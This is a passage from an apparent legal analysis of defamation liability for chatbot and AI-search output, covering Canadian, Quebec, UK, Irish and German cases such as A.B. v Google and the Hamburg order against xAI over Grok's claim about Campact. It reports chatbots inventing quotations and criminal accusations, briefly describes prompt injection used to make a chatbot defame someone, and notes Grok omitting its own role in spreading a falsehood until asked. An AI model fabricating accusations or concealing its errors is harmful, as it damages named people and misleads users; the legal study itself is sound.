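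Gratton (2019) attributes the model to two law professors, Emily Laidlaw and Hilary Young. Under the model, a platform would not assess whether a complaint was justified. If the author stood by the post, it would stay online and the dispute would be between the author and the complainant. A platform that ignored its duties would face a fine, not damages for defamation. Winkler, a lawyer, objects to this in Legal Matters Canada. He argues that a platform should be liable as a secondary publisher once it has notice, but should have a complete defence if it follows the takedown procedure.

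The proposed scheme depends on an author who can answer the complaint. If MacIsaac had complained under it, Google would have had nobody to forward his notice to. Google could have responded in the author's place, but then it would have been defending its own text, and there would have been no reason to treat it as a neutral carrier. A court would more likely find that the exemption does not cover generated summaries, because a company that composes an answer is not passively hosting it. Ontario does not appear to have enacted the proposals.

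### Quebec's fault rule and *A.B. v Google*

Quebec's private law descends from French civil law and has no strict liability for defamation. Under article 1457 of its Civil Code, a claimant must prove that the defendant failed to act as a reasonable person would have in the circumstances, and that this fault caused an injury. In Quebec, MacIsaac would therefore have had to prove a lack of reasonable care as part of his claim.

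The leading decision on search engines concerns a real-estate businessman whom the courts call A.B. In 2006 a former employee wrote on a complaints website that A.B. had been convicted of child molestation in 1984. A.B., who had no criminal record, found the post in April 2007, the month New York's one-year deadline for suing its author expired. Google first refused to remove its link to the post, citing Section 230. It removed the link from its Canadian site in 2009, after the police certified that A.B. had no convictions, and did so again when the link reappeared.

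In 2015 Google changed its position because it had concluded from *Crookes* that a link was not defamatory. It deleted the title and snippet but kept the bare web address in its results. A.B. sued, and in March 2023 the trial judge awarded him $500,000.

Both sides appealed. In *A.B. c. Google* (2026), decided on 11 February, Justice Moore of the Quebec Court of Appeal agreed that Google was at fault. He held that *Crookes* did not settle the matter because it concerned publication in the common law and an author who had put links in an article. Quebec has its own rule for intermediaries in section 22 of a 2001 statute on information technology. A search service is not responsible for what its users do, but it may become so if it learns that they are using it for an illicit activity and does not act promptly. Moore contrasted this with the broader immunity in Section 230.

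A complaint alone does not trigger the duty. Moore required a reasonable level of certainty that the material is illicit, and accepted that in some cases a company may wait for a court to rule. A.B.'s case required no weighing because the only question was whether he had a conviction, and Google knew that he did not.

Moore reduced the compensation to $25,000, partly because Google had committed no fault before 2015 and partly because only a very precise search would have brought up the bare link. Nobody had proved that anyone reached the post through Google after that date. This would have been a serious problem in a common-law defamation claim, but Moore allowed compensation for the psychological harm of knowing that the link could resurface at any time. He then added $1.5 million in punitive damages under Quebec's human rights charter. Google said it had believed its policy was lawful.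 Moore rejected this argument because the company knew that the accusation was false and how its decision was affecting A.B.

An AI Overview would be hard to bring under section 22, which deals with responsibility for users' activities, because a false summary is Google's own output. A court would probably apply the general rule of fault instead. If nobody had yet complained about the Overview, the claimant would have to show that Google had designed or run the system carelessly, much as MacIsaac proposed to do in Ontario. The claim would be considerably easier after a complaint. Someone in MacIsaac's position could send Google a police certificate, and Google would have little excuse if it kept showing the accusation.

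The remedies in *A.B.* also matter for AI systems. A.B. asked for an order removing any page on which his name appeared within fifteen words of terms such as "child molester". The trial judge refused because the order could have hidden news reports of the judgment that cleared him, and the appeal court left that decision in place. It also kept an injunction that stopped Google from showing users in Quebec any page that named him on two complaints websites. A generated accusation has no fixed address to block, so a claimant might have to ask for something closer to the order A.B. was refused. Moore accepted that technical limits could excuse a company when a link keeps reappearing despite the company's efforts. An AI operator would surely make the same argument about a model that repeats an accusation in new words.

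The decision does not bind judges in other provinces, but Knoke (2026), in *A Crack In Crookes*, expects claimants there to cite it when arguing that an intermediary that knows material is clearly defamatory must act without waiting for a court order. The Supreme Court of Canada may get a chance to decide the issue. Its docket for *A.B. v. Google LLC* (2026) lists A.B.'s request for permission to appeal in April and Google's in May. As of late October, the court had not announced a decision on either request.

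On 1 December 2026, Quebec's Superior Court authorised a class action against Google over deceptive advertisements containing deepfakes of Prime Minister Mark Carney, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec court authorizes class-action against Google over Carney 'deepfakes'* (2026). Authorisation lets the case proceed but does not establish that Google is liable. If outside advertisers supplied the deepfakes, Google can argue more convincingly that it was an intermediary than it could in a dispute about an AI Overview.

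## An invented quotation and the law of the United Kingdom

Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist, found himself quoted on The Enlightened Mindset, a website he did not recall hearing of and which he and Edwards describe as clickbait. The article asked whether an AI-generated Hagrid might replace the actor Robbie Coltrane in future Harry Potter films. It quoted Binns as saying that robots may mimic emotions but cannot feel them, and said he worked at Cambridge. A language model had apparently invented the quotation, as models have done with several other people. To test the law, Binns and Edwards assume, without proof, that the model was ChatGPT.

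As of December 2026, no British court appears to have ruled on whether a company is liable for defamatory text that its AI system generated. Cleary, in *3 potential ways generative AI could lead to defamation claims*, knew of no such case in England and Wales. Huq (2026) wrote in November, in *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?*, that English courts "may soon face" the question of liability for harmful chatbot speech. The nearest English case is probably Labour MP Jess Asato's High Court claim against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. But that claim concerns sexualised images that users generate, not false statements in text, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*.

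A false statement that someone has a criminal conviction would support a stronger defamation claim than a bland remark about robots. For example, a chatbot might tell one of Ines Harrowby's clients that Harrowby went to prison for fraud, and a site like The Enlightened Mindset might repeat this in an article that the same model wrote. According to UK Human Rights Blog, Microsoft's Copilot made a similar error in Germany when it described the journalist Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes whose trials he had covered.

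### Serious harm

In England and Wales, the serious harm threshold comes from section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a claimant must prove as a fact that the words seriously harmed their reputation among the people who read them, or probably will. It rejected the Court of Appeal's view that it was enough for words of that kind to tend to cause serious harm. Bruno Lachaux, a French engineer living in the United Arab Emirates, had sued over newspaper articles reporting his former wife's allegations that he had abused her. He still won, because the judge could infer serious harm from the gravity of the allegations, the size of the readership and the likelihood that some readers knew him or would meet him later.

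The words attributed to Binns are harmless in themselves, but harmless words can be defamatory if they imply something discreditable. In *Tolley v Fry* (1931), a chocolate company used a caricature of an amateur golfer in an advertisement without asking him. The House of Lords accepted that people might think he had taken money for it and betrayed his amateur status. Binns and Edwards similarly suggest that an association with a dubious website might lower an academic's reputation. But the claim would satisfy section 1 only if readers thought much less of Binns for giving a comment to a poor website. A court would probably dismiss it unless there was evidence that a funder or employer had held the comment against him.

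He might do better under copyright law. Section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people a right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them, and they don't have to prove harm to their reputation. But it is doubtful whether two sentences in someone else's article amount to a literary work.

The accusation against Harrowby is much graver. English courts distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. A reported conviction belongs in the first and gravest category. The allegations of criminal acts in a case described in Simkins' *"Free software" activist wins libel claim over alleged responsibility for harassment campaign* belonged there too. The claimant, Dr Garrett, won even though his case on serious harm rested entirely on inference.

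A judge can only infer harm if there were readers, and a chatbot's answer may have had only one, compared with thousands for an article on a busy website. English judges have said that when the audience is small, who the readers are matters more than how many there were, so a single client who took her business elsewhere might be enough for Harrowby. If the only reader knew at once that the accusation was false, as in Walters's case against OpenAI, the claim would probably fail. Nataly Tedone, a reputation lawyer writing on the media-law blog Inforrm, expects such a claimant to struggle to meet the threshold.

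Before 2013, a claimant in England could win even if nobody believed the libel, although the damages would be lower. An operator can now argue that people know not to trust chatbots, so their answers do no serious harm. Binns and Edwards find no conclusive evidence of such distrust. They point out that customers pay for these systems, and that some are built into search engines and legal databases with a reputation for reliability. Readers of the Hagrid article had no reason to distrust the quotation as a chatbot's work, because the site did not tell them that an AI had written it.

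### Author, editor or publisher

Harrowby must also show that the defendant published the accusation, which the website clearly did. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's work, describes liability for this kind of "robo-journalism" as straightforward.

It is less clear whether the chatbot's operator published the answer to Harrowby's client. The operator would cite the snippet decision, *Metropolitan*. If the operator had ignored a complaint, Harrowby would cite *Tamiz*. According to Shoosmiths, the Taskforce thinks even a developer that has only licensed its model might be a publisher if it has enough practical ability to prevent further publication.

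If the court finds that the operator did publish the answer, its main hope is section 1 of the *Defamation Act 1996*, the statutory version of innocent dissemination. The operator must prove that it was not the "author, editor or publisher" of the statement and that it took reasonable care. It must also prove that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was contributing to the publication of a defamatory statement. The Act excludes authors from this defence, although Binns and Edwards describe it as open to them.

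The Act gives each of these words a special meaning. An author is "the originator of the statement", unless that person did not intend it to be published at all. An editor has "editorial or equivalent responsibility" for the content or the decision to publish it. A publisher is a business that issues material to the public, or a section of the public, and issues the statement in the course of that business. This is narrower than the ordinary legal meaning of publishing, so a company can publish a libel without being its "publisher" under the Act.

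Subsection (3) lists people who do not count as authors, editors or publishers if they only do the activity described. The list resembles Australia's and includes booksellers, live broadcasters and operators of systems that retrieve, copy, distribute or make available a statement electronically. In other cases, a court may reason by analogy with the list.

As in Australia, Harrowby would argue that the accusation originated in the operator's own system. A statement must already exist before anyone can retrieve, copy or distribute it. The exclusions for live broadcasters and communications networks also assume that the statement was made or sent by another person whom the defendant cannot control. A court judging whether a distributor took reasonable care must consider the "previous conduct or character of the author, editor or publisher", so the drafters evidently assumed that a distributor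 would be handling somebody else's words.

The operator might invoke the exception for a person who did not intend their statement to be published at all. That exception fits someone whose private diary is stolen and printed. The operator intended its system's answers to reach users, even though nobody at the company knew what this answer would contain.

The operator could instead argue, as it could in Australia, that an originator must be a person and that the company only provides an automated service. No employee took responsibility for the answer or decided to publish it. The definition of an editor also favours the operator more than the Australian statute does, which excludes anyone with even the capacity to exercise editorial control. A chatbot company could add that answering one person privately is not issuing material to the public, though Google could hardly argue this about an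 AI Overview. If the system doesn't quite fit anything in subsection (3), the court could extend the list by analogy, since Parliament could not have foreseen language models in 1996. Binns and Edwards think this provision might leave the companies some "wiggle room".

Harrowby's reading fits the Act better when a model has invented, merged or misread something. Subsection (3) protects people who are "only involved" in the activities it lists, and an operator whose system composed the accusation has done more than make it available. Booksellers and networks pass on words that somebody else supplied, so the analogy with them fails when the operator's own system produced the words.

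The operator's reading is much more persuasive when the accusation came from outside, as when the system quotes the angry client's blog word for word. Cleary also describes prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system with hidden or carefully worded instructions. If an attacker used prompt injection to make a chatbot call Harrowby a fraudster, the attacker would be the more natural author, and the operator would look more like a network that the attacker had abused.

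The Enlightened Mindset could not use section 1 on either reading, because a site whose business is issuing articles to the public is a commercial publisher, whoever wrote them. Binns and Edwards suggest, by contrast, that the site might count as a republisher of ChatGPT's words and so be able to use an intermediary's defences.

OpenAI's position would depend on how the site worked. If the owner read the article before posting it, OpenAI would already have communicated the quotation to one person, and might also be responsible for foreseeable republication. If the site generated and posted articles automatically, its visitors would be the first people to read the quotation. OpenAI could then argue more plausibly that it had only supplied a publisher with a tool.

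### Reasonable care and complaints

An operator that is not the author, editor or publisher must still prove that it took care and had no reason to suspect a libel. Binns and Edwards think this would be very hard, because the companies know that their models produce false statements. The Act's wording supports their argument, since it refers to "a defamatory statement" and not to the particular statement complained of. But a court would more likely look for a specific warning, like the trade-paper notices that Mudie's library missed.

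Once Harrowby complains, the operator can no longer say it did not know. *Godfrey v Demon*, the English internet case on innocent dissemination, also involved words falsely attributed to the claimant. In January 1997 an unknown person in the United States posted an obscene message to a newsgroup about Thailand and made it look as though Laurence Godfrey, a lecturer living in England, had written it. Godfrey faxed Demon, an internet provider that carried the newsgroup, to say the message was a forgery. Demon could have deleted its copy but left it up for about ten days, until it expired. The judge accepted that Demon was not the author, editor or publisher, but held that section 1 did not protect it after the fax arrived.

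The 1996 Act also gives an operator a way to end the dispute even if it was the author. Under sections 2 to 4, it can offer to correct the statement, apologise and pay compensation, and a judge will set the amount if the parties cannot agree. If Harrowby refuses, the offer is a defence unless she proves that the operator knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement referred to her and was both false and defamatory. This will usually be hard to prove, because an operator rarely knows about an answer before someone complains. But an operator that relies on its offer cannot use any other defence.

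### Protections for websites and hosts

Section 10 of the 2013 Act protects people who are not the author, editor or publisher, as the 1996 Act defines those terms. A court can hear a claim against them only if it is not reasonably practicable to sue the author, editor or publisher. If a chatbot repeats the angry client's accusation and the operator is only the provider of a system, Harrowby would have to sue the client instead, if she could. If the model invented the accusation, there may be nobody else to sue, and her claim against the operator could go ahead. An operator that successfully argues that nobody is the author also loses the protection of section 10.

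In Binns's case there is at least a website owner to sue, but he and Edwards expect that the owner would be hard to identify, might well be abroad and might have no substantial assets. If Binns could not realistically sue the owner, section 10 would not stop him from suing OpenAI.

Section 5 gives the operator of a website a defence if it did not post the statement itself. Harrowby could defeat this defence by showing that she could not identify the poster, that she sent the operator a notice of complaint and that the operator did not respond as the regulations require. The operator has 48 hours to forward the complaint to the poster, and must remove the post if the poster does not reply in time.

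A discussion forum could use this procedure if a user pasted in a chatbot's answer about Harrowby, but the chatbot's operator would have nobody to forward the complaint to. Shoosmiths reports that the Taskforce considered it unclear how section 5 applies to AI-generated content, and asks who, if anyone, a court would treat as the poster. The user who asked about Harrowby did not post the answer. If anyone did, it was the operator, which would then have no defence under section 5. The Enlightened Mindset could not use the defence either, because it posted the article itself.

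The United Kingdom has also kept the hosting rules in the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002, which it adopted as a member of the European Union. They protect a company from paying damages for storing information that a user provided. The company loses this protection if it knows the information is unlawful, or knows of facts that make this apparent, and does not act quickly to remove it. Binns and Edwards cite other scholars who point out that a chatbot's users provide only their prompts. The rules might therefore protect an operator if a user typed a libel about Harrowby into the chatbot, but not if the chatbot wrote one in reply.

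### Defences that depend on belief

An author still has defences. The defence of truth does not depend on anyone's state of mind, but it fails if the conviction was invented. The 2013 Act also has defences of honest opinion and publication on a matter of public interest, but both depend on what the defendant believed, so they are difficult to apply when no person chose the words.

Section 3 protects an opinion that an honest person could have held on facts that existed at the time. As Wills has argued, an operator may lose this defence because nobody at the company holds the opinion in its model's output. A defendant that publishes someone else's opinion loses the defence only if it knew or ought to have known that the author did not hold that opinion. An operator could argue that the model was the author, but this rule covers only statements by "another person", and a model is not a person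 in law.

The Court of Appeal has been fairly generous about what counts as an opinion. RPC's *Take 10* (2026) reports that in *Vince v Tice* the court refused to limit the defence to statements that are "obviously" opinion. A chatbot's remark that Harrowby is a careless accountant might qualify, but a claim that she went to prison would not. The quotation in the Hagrid article would not qualify either, because although it expresses an opinion about robots, the claim that Binns said it is a false statement of fact.

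Section 4 protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the defendant reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. The *Guardian* used this defence successfully, along with truth, when the actor Noel Clarke sued it. According to Mondaq's *High Court dismisses high profile libel claim*, the 2025 decision shows that judges will examine a publisher's general approach, including how it investigated the story. An AI company could not call journalists or editors to testify about why they published the accusation against Harrowby, because nobody decided to publish it. Section 4 requires a belief about publishing "the statement complained of", so a sincere belief among the company's staff that a chatbot is useful to the public would not be enough.

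Whittaker, one of the experts who supported the Taskforce's drafting, accordingly reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that several common defences will not be available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed. An employee who checked a statement before release could form a belief about it. But Mishcon de Reya notes that the Taskforce also considers manual review a reason to treat a company as a publisher. A site like The Enlightened Mindset is a publisher anyway, so it would lose nothing by reviewing its articles, and an editor could have emailed Binns to ask about the quotation. Reviewing every answer would be impractical for a chatbot operator.

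The operator could argue that denying it these defences would violate its freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Huq, writing about negligence claims, argues that developers should be able to invoke Article 10 even if a chatbot generated the words. Huq cites, among other cases, *Delfi v Estonia* (2015), where the European Court of Human Rights accepted that making a news site liable for its readers' comments interfered with the site's freedom of expression, but found the interference justified.

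Article 10 is not a free-standing defence in English law, as Huq acknowledges, but English courts must act compatibly with it. They must also consider the claimant's right to private life, which can include reputation. An operator might use Article 10 to argue for a workable version of the opinion defence. That argument seems unlikely to help when the system has invented a conviction, since the public has little interest in receiving such false information.

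### Suing an American company and the one-year limit

Most of the companies that Harrowby might sue are American. Under section 9 of the 2013 Act, an English court can hear a claim against a defendant domiciled outside the United Kingdom only if England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place to sue, out of all the places where the statement was published. New Law Journal (2023) calls this the main jurisdictional hurdle for a libel claim against a publisher based in the United States.

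Craig Wright, an Australian living in England, claimed to have invented Bitcoin. Roger Ver called him a fraud online, and people around the world saw the accusation. In *Wright v Ver* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the English courts could not hear Wright's defamation claim because he had not shown that England was clearly the best place for it.

Harrowby's claim would be better suited to an English court. Her clients and reputation are in England, and the client who received the chatbot's answer read it there. The company could reply that people elsewhere had received similar answers, since section 9 also counts statements that make substantially the same accusation. But few people in Ohio would ask about an English accountant. Binns also works in England, but he might have more trouble because The Enlightened Mindset's readers could be anywhere.

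Suing a British subsidiary does not usually solve the problem. In *Richardson v Facebook* (2015), a woman complained about a fake Facebook profile and a blog that impersonated her. Her claims failed because she had sued Facebook UK and Google UK, which did not run the services.

A claimant in England also has only a year to sue, unless the court allows more time. Under section 8 of the 2013 Act, the year does not restart when a publisher repeats substantially the same statement in much the same way. Cleary cites *Deman v Associated Newspapers* (2016), in which the claimant was too late to sue over a 2011 article, even though someone had read it in 2014. Cleary asks whether a court would apply the same rule to answers that a model generates years apart.

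If section 8 applied, an operator that had not been sued for a year could safely repeat the accusation. But it applies only if the first publication was to the public or a section of the public. A private answer to one client probably does not qualify, so each new answer would give Harrowby another year to sue. Google would have a better argument if an AI Overview had shown everyone much the same accusation from the start.

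### Paul Tweed's proposed group action

People who cannot afford to sue alone might share the cost of a claim. In 2025 Paul Tweed, a Belfast libel lawyer who had recently won €100,000 from the BBC for the former Sinn Féin president Gerry Adams, announced plans for a group action against OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon. Legal IT Insider's *High profile libel lawyer prepares group action against tech giants* reported that he had 25 to 30 interested clients and thought it "very likely" that he would bring a claim within six months. He planned to complain about defamation by chatbots, the use of his clients' work to train models, and fake AI-written biographies that he says Amazon sells. That June, Irish Legal News' *Paul Tweed building case against tech companies over defamatory AI chatbots* cited a newspaper report that he was also building a test case against Meta over its AI assistant.

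Tweed argues that a chatbot's output is new material and therefore falls outside the protections for intermediaries. Harrowby would make much the same argument about the word "originator". Tweed has found it harder to combine a suitable court, defendant and source of funding, which he compared to solving a Rubik's cube. The companies have offices in Ireland, but Ireland allows class actions only to a limited extent and bars outside investors from funding claims. Tweed told The Journal that, in a separate case on screen addiction, he planned to get round the lack of class actions by forming a non-profit group.

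Defamation is also an awkward basis for a group claim, because each claimant has to prove what the system said about them, who read it and what harm it did. Claimants could still share the cost of arguing common legal points, such as whether an operator is the author of its model's answers. Tweed wrote to a parliamentary committee in February 2025 asking for immediate legislation. UK Human Rights Blog described the group action as still in preparation in November 2025, and no report of a filed claim had appeared by December 2026.

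### Scotland, Northern Ireland and Ireland

In August 2022, Scotland replaced section 1 of the 1996 Act with the Defamation and Malicious Publication (Scotland) Act 2021. The new Act also has a serious harm threshold, but a claimant can generally sue only the author, editor or publisher of a statement. A chatbot operator that was none of these would not have to prove reasonable care, so the meaning of "originator" could decide a Scottish case.

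Northern Ireland has no serious harm threshold, which would remove Binns's biggest obstacle if he had a reputation to protect there. In the Republic of Ireland, the Defamation Act 2009 allows people to sue without proving any particular damage and includes a defence similar to section 1 of the 1996 Act. Ireland also applies the European Union's hosting exemption, now in the Digital Services Act, instead of the older rules the United Kingdom has kept.

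## The Hamburg injunction over Grok's claim about Campact

On 23 September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI, the American company behind the chatbot Grok, to stop claiming that Campact, a German campaign group, drew heavily on federal money. Grok had made the claim in a public post on the social network X nearly seven weeks earlier. Campact did not have to show that xAI had been careless or that it had lost donations because of the post. German law has no civil wrong called defamation. It reaches this result through other rules, which also governed the later Munich case about Google's AI Overviews.

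### The personality right

Germany's Criminal Code punishes defamation, but section 823(1) of the Civil Code, the main provision on compensation for wrongs, protects life, body, health, freedom, property "or another right" without mentioning reputation. In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, relied on those last words to recognise a general right of personality, which it derived from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free personal development. The claimant was a lawyer who had sent a newspaper a formal demand for a correction, which the paper edited and printed as a reader's letter. The right therefore covers some wrongs that fit English libel law badly, probably including the quotation that a model invented and attributed to Reuben Binns.

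Companies and associations also have a version of the right. In the Google case, the regional court (Landgericht, or LG) explained that the right protects them particularly when a statement affects their standing as a business or an employer (LG München I, 2026).

To decide whether an attack on someone's reputation is unlawful, a German court weighs that person's personality right against the speaker's freedom of expression. The result depends largely on whether the statement is one of fact or opinion. A statement is factual if evidence could prove or disprove it. People must usually put up with true statements of fact, even harmful ones, but not with untrue ones. Opinions get more protection, even when they are unreasonable or impolite, but they lose much of it if they rest on false facts. If a chatbot called Ines Harrowby a careless accountant because she had filed two returns late, the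 court would ask whether she had in fact filed them late.

Harrowby would not normally have to prove that a damaging factual claim was false. German civil courts borrow a rule from criminal defamation law that requires the speaker to prove a factual claim true, but only if it would harm the person's reputation. The Munich judges did not think that saying a publisher worked with a debt-collection firm was damaging enough, so the publisher had to disprove the statement and lost on the point.

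### Orders to stop

Section 1004 of the German Civil Code lets property owners demand that others stop interfering with their property, and courts apply it by analogy to personality rights. Because its purpose is to end the interference, the claimant does not have to prove fault. Damages under section 823 do require intention or negligence. German law is therefore about as strict as English law for injunctions against false statements, but closer to Quebec law for damages.

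Before going to court, the claimant usually sends a warning letter asking the speaker to promise not to repeat the statement and to agree to pay a penalty if they do. Deleting the statement is normally not enough, because the court presumes that someone who has made it once may make it again. This presumption fits chatbots, because a model may generate the same accusation when asked again.

If the speaker refuses, the claimant can apply for an interim injunction, a temporary order that a court can make within weeks. The claimant only has to make the facts credible, often with a sworn statement, and the judges may decide without a hearing if the matter is urgent. The speaker can object afterwards and can force the claimant to bring a full lawsuit.

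### Adoption and the Kiel decision

These rules do not settle who is liable for statements that appear on a company's website but come from someone else. A company that only helps spread such statements is an indirect interferer, liable only if it breaches a duty to check. If it adopts the statements, it becomes a direct interferer and is liable as if they were its own.

According to the test that LG München I took from the Federal Court of Justice, a company adopts content when it visibly takes responsibility for it. A court decides this from the point of view of a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, and should be slow to find that a company has adopted somebody else's words. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice held that a clinic-review site had adopted a patient's review. After the clinic complained, the operator had edited the review on its own judgement without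 consulting the patient.

The Kiel Regional Court applied such rules to software in February 2024. A company-information service automatically collected notices from public registers and published them on each company's page. It wrongly reported that one company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets, because its software had attached a notice to the wrong firm. The court held the service liable as a direct interferer, even though no employee had chosen the words, because the service had deliberately used the software to publish such information. *SR Legal Monitor Q4 2024* (2024) lists the case as one of liability for "Incorrectly Programmed AI".

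The program in Kiel made the same kind of mistake as a chatbot that attributes her namesake's conviction to Harrowby, although it did not write answers to questions as Grok does. The service argued that the process was automatic, which is also the defence AI companies use.

### The post of 6 August 2025

Grok has its own account on X, where it replies publicly to users who address it. On 6 August 2025 it answered a German-speaking user by listing institutions that it described as heavily dependent on state funding between 2005 and 2025. The list included three environmental associations and an energy think tank. Grok wrote that Campact received a high share of its income from federal funds and was "politically active". It named the television news programme *Tagesschau* and reports of the German parliament as sources.

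Private donors fund Campact, as heise online's *LG Hamburg* explains, and it does not even have a charity's tax privileges. According to Hogan Lovells' note *Campact v. XAI*, the group found out about the claim because the exchange was public on X. Campact therefore avoided the difficulty Brian Hood would have faced in proving what other people had read in private chats.

The accusation that Campact takes public money was also much milder than a claim of a bribery conviction, since many respectable organisations take public money. But it suggests that the government pays for a political campaign group's opinions, and the Hamburg judges considered it damaging in context. Campact might well have failed to meet England's serious harm threshold, but Germany has no such threshold for an injunction.

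### The court's reasons

The order in LG Hamburg (2025) gives about a page of reasons, starting with why a German court could hear the case. Grok had replied in German, under a German post, to German users. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the court relied on these facts rather than on the general availability of X and Grok in Germany.

The judges then held that an average reader would understand from the post that Campact received state money. Campact denied receiving any, directly or indirectly. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to make a credible case that it was true. The company had an opportunity to respond but offered nothing on this point, so the judges treated the claim as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings. They therefore did not have to examine Campact's accounts or the sources Grok had named.

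The judges thought users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok told them its statements were based on facts. They rejected the idea that readers would not take the statements as factual because an AI had written them. Eugene Volokh has made a similar point about OpenAI's advertising. The Hamburg judges mentioned no accuracy warning like those that helped OpenAI in Georgia, and xAI may not have raised one, so a company that displays a prominent warning could still argue that its case is different. The judges also cited no evidence of how X's users regard Grok, but German judges ordinarily decide for themselves how an average reader would understand a statement.

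The judges wrote only two sentences on responsibility. They held that xAI had to answer for the AI-generated statements because it operated the account, and that it had "at any rate" adopted them by presenting them there.

Adoption is an odd explanation for this, since it normally makes a company responsible for somebody else's words, and the judges did not identify anybody else who had said this about Campact. The phrase "at any rate" (*jedenfalls*) let them avoid deciding whether the post was xAI's own statement. If it was, xAI was responsible without any adoption, and if Grok had taken the claim from a web page, xAI was still responsible because it had published the claim under its product's name, apparently without distancing itself. The judges did not discuss the Federal Court's advice to be slow to find adoption. That advice protects sites that display their users' opinions, and it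 has less force when only the company's product posts on the account.

A court in Berlin later took a much narrower view of an operator's responsibility for AI text, though under trade mark law. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that a search engine's AI answers named cheap imitations of well-known scents. It argued that the operator had created the answers, or had at least adopted them. On 1 June 2026 the judges refused an injunction. They found that the operator merely provided the technical means of presenting content from other websites, and that it did not steer the content of the answers or give the impression that they were part of its own commercial communication.

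European trade mark law requires the defendant to have used the mark in its own commercial communication. Responsibility for a false statement is a different question, so a search company could win the perfume case and lose Campact's without the rulings conflicting. The answers in the Berlin case also had a source, because the websites did compare the perfumes. Even so, an AI company sued under the personality right would probably want to cite the finding that the company does not steer what its system writes.

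### The penalty and later proceedings

The court threatened xAI with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It could order detention instead of a fine, or if a fine could not be collected, for up to six months, with a limit of two years in total. These are the standard maximum penalties in such orders. Any fine would go to the state, not to Campact. A court can impose a fine only for a culpable breach, so xAI might escape one if the claim reappeared despite serious efforts to prevent it. Rewording the claim would probably not help, because German courts generally extend a ban to later statements with the same substance.

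The judges set the value of the case at €10,000. German court fees and statutory lawyers' fees are based on this value, which is not an award to Campact. The low figure kept those fees down, and the judges ordered xAI to pay them. Campact got a quick and fairly cheap order but no compensation, which it would have had to seek in a separate action by proving fault and loss.

The judges granted the injunction without an oral hearing. They considered the matter urgent because the post was still online and Campact had acted quickly enough. Because xAI did not say whether the claim was true, they did not have to test much of the argument. They also mistakenly described the defendant, instead of Campact, as the German association.

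After the order, heise online tested Grok, which correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact. Grok added that misinformation about this was circulating, but did not mention its own part in spreading it until asked. One correct answer is weak evidence that xAI had fixed the problem for every phrasing of the question.

heise online described the main proceedings as still pending. An interim injunction does not start a full action by itself, however, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no public report of a main judgment, an objection or an appeal. xAI may have decided that a dispute over one line in a post was not worth pursuing. It could still object, because German law sets no fixed deadline for objecting to an injunction made without a hearing.

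A fuller case would probably include an argument about freedom of expression. According to heise online, xAI could not rely on it, but the Hamburg judges did not discuss it. The Munich judges later accepted that a foreign company can in principle invoke this freedom. They gave it less weight for an AI-generated opinion, which results from an algorithm and does not express anybody's conviction. Freedom of expression would rarely protect a false statement of fact like Grok's.

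### Private chats and licensed models

The Hamburg order does not settle what happens when a chatbot defames someone in a private conversation. Grok might, for example, falsely tell one of Harrowby's clients in Germany that she had stolen from them. A false statement to one other person can violate the personality right, and xAI presents answers under Grok's name in private chats as it does on X. But the judges held xAI responsible because it operated a public account, and found the matter urgent because the post was still available. xAI could also argue that nobody but the client was likely to see the answer.

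The judges also did not have to distinguish a model's developer from the operator of a chatbot, because xAI was both. If a bank put a licensed model on its website under its own name, the reasoning about adoption would suggest that the bank was liable for the model's output.

In a case heard in May 2026, the Hamm Higher Regional Court reached a similar result in a judgment published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. A visitor to the website of a company offering cosmetic treatments asked its chatbot whether the two doctors who ran the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot wrongly answered yes. The company argued that the system worked autonomously and that an outside contractor had built it using only the company's own accurate texts.

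The judges still treated the answers as the company's own conduct. They compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a user's answers. In 2021, the Federal Court of Justice had attributed that program's output to the company offering it. The judges also found that the chatbot's operator had enough control over what it told customers, because after a complaint the operator had easily stopped the error with a new instruction to the model and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. By that reasoning, OpenAI's block on questions about Hood would be evidence that it controlled ChatGPT's answers.

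This case concerned misleading advertising, not the personality right, and the judges allowed a further appeal. The consumer association sued only the company using the chatbot, so the judges did not decide whether the contractor or the developer of an underlying model would also have been liable.

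## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop telling users that two publishing companies were involved in scams. xAI had offered almost no defence in Hamburg, but Google argued its case at an oral hearing and lost on most points. The Munich judges therefore had to address automation, source links, the search-engine precedents and the European hosting exemption. Their judgment is a better guide to how German courts may treat AI summaries than the order Campact won against xAI, although it is only an interim ruling and Google has said it will appeal.

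### The searches and the complaint

One claimant is a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints, which sells its titles through its online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other, which it owns, publishes books and magazines about technology and history under the name GeraMond. According to LG München I, a search on 20 January 2026 combined the shop's name with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that word to people who typed the name.

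The AI Overview above the results began with "Yes" and stated that Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious business practices. It then listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it. A search on 26 January produced a different text with much the same message. Together, the Overviews accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly taken out, chasing people who had already paid, and changing names and web addresses to make themselves hard to identify. The later text added that the publishing house billed people for "business listings" after phone calls that never took place.

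A publisher of history magazines would be unlikely to sell business listings. The accusation came from a law firm's article, cited in both Overviews, that warned about an unrelated company and mentioned neither publisher. The Overviews also named other firms as connected to the publishers, though none of the linked pages made that connection. The system had apparently merged separate businesses, much as it might merge Ines Harrowby with her namesake, and presented the connection as fact.

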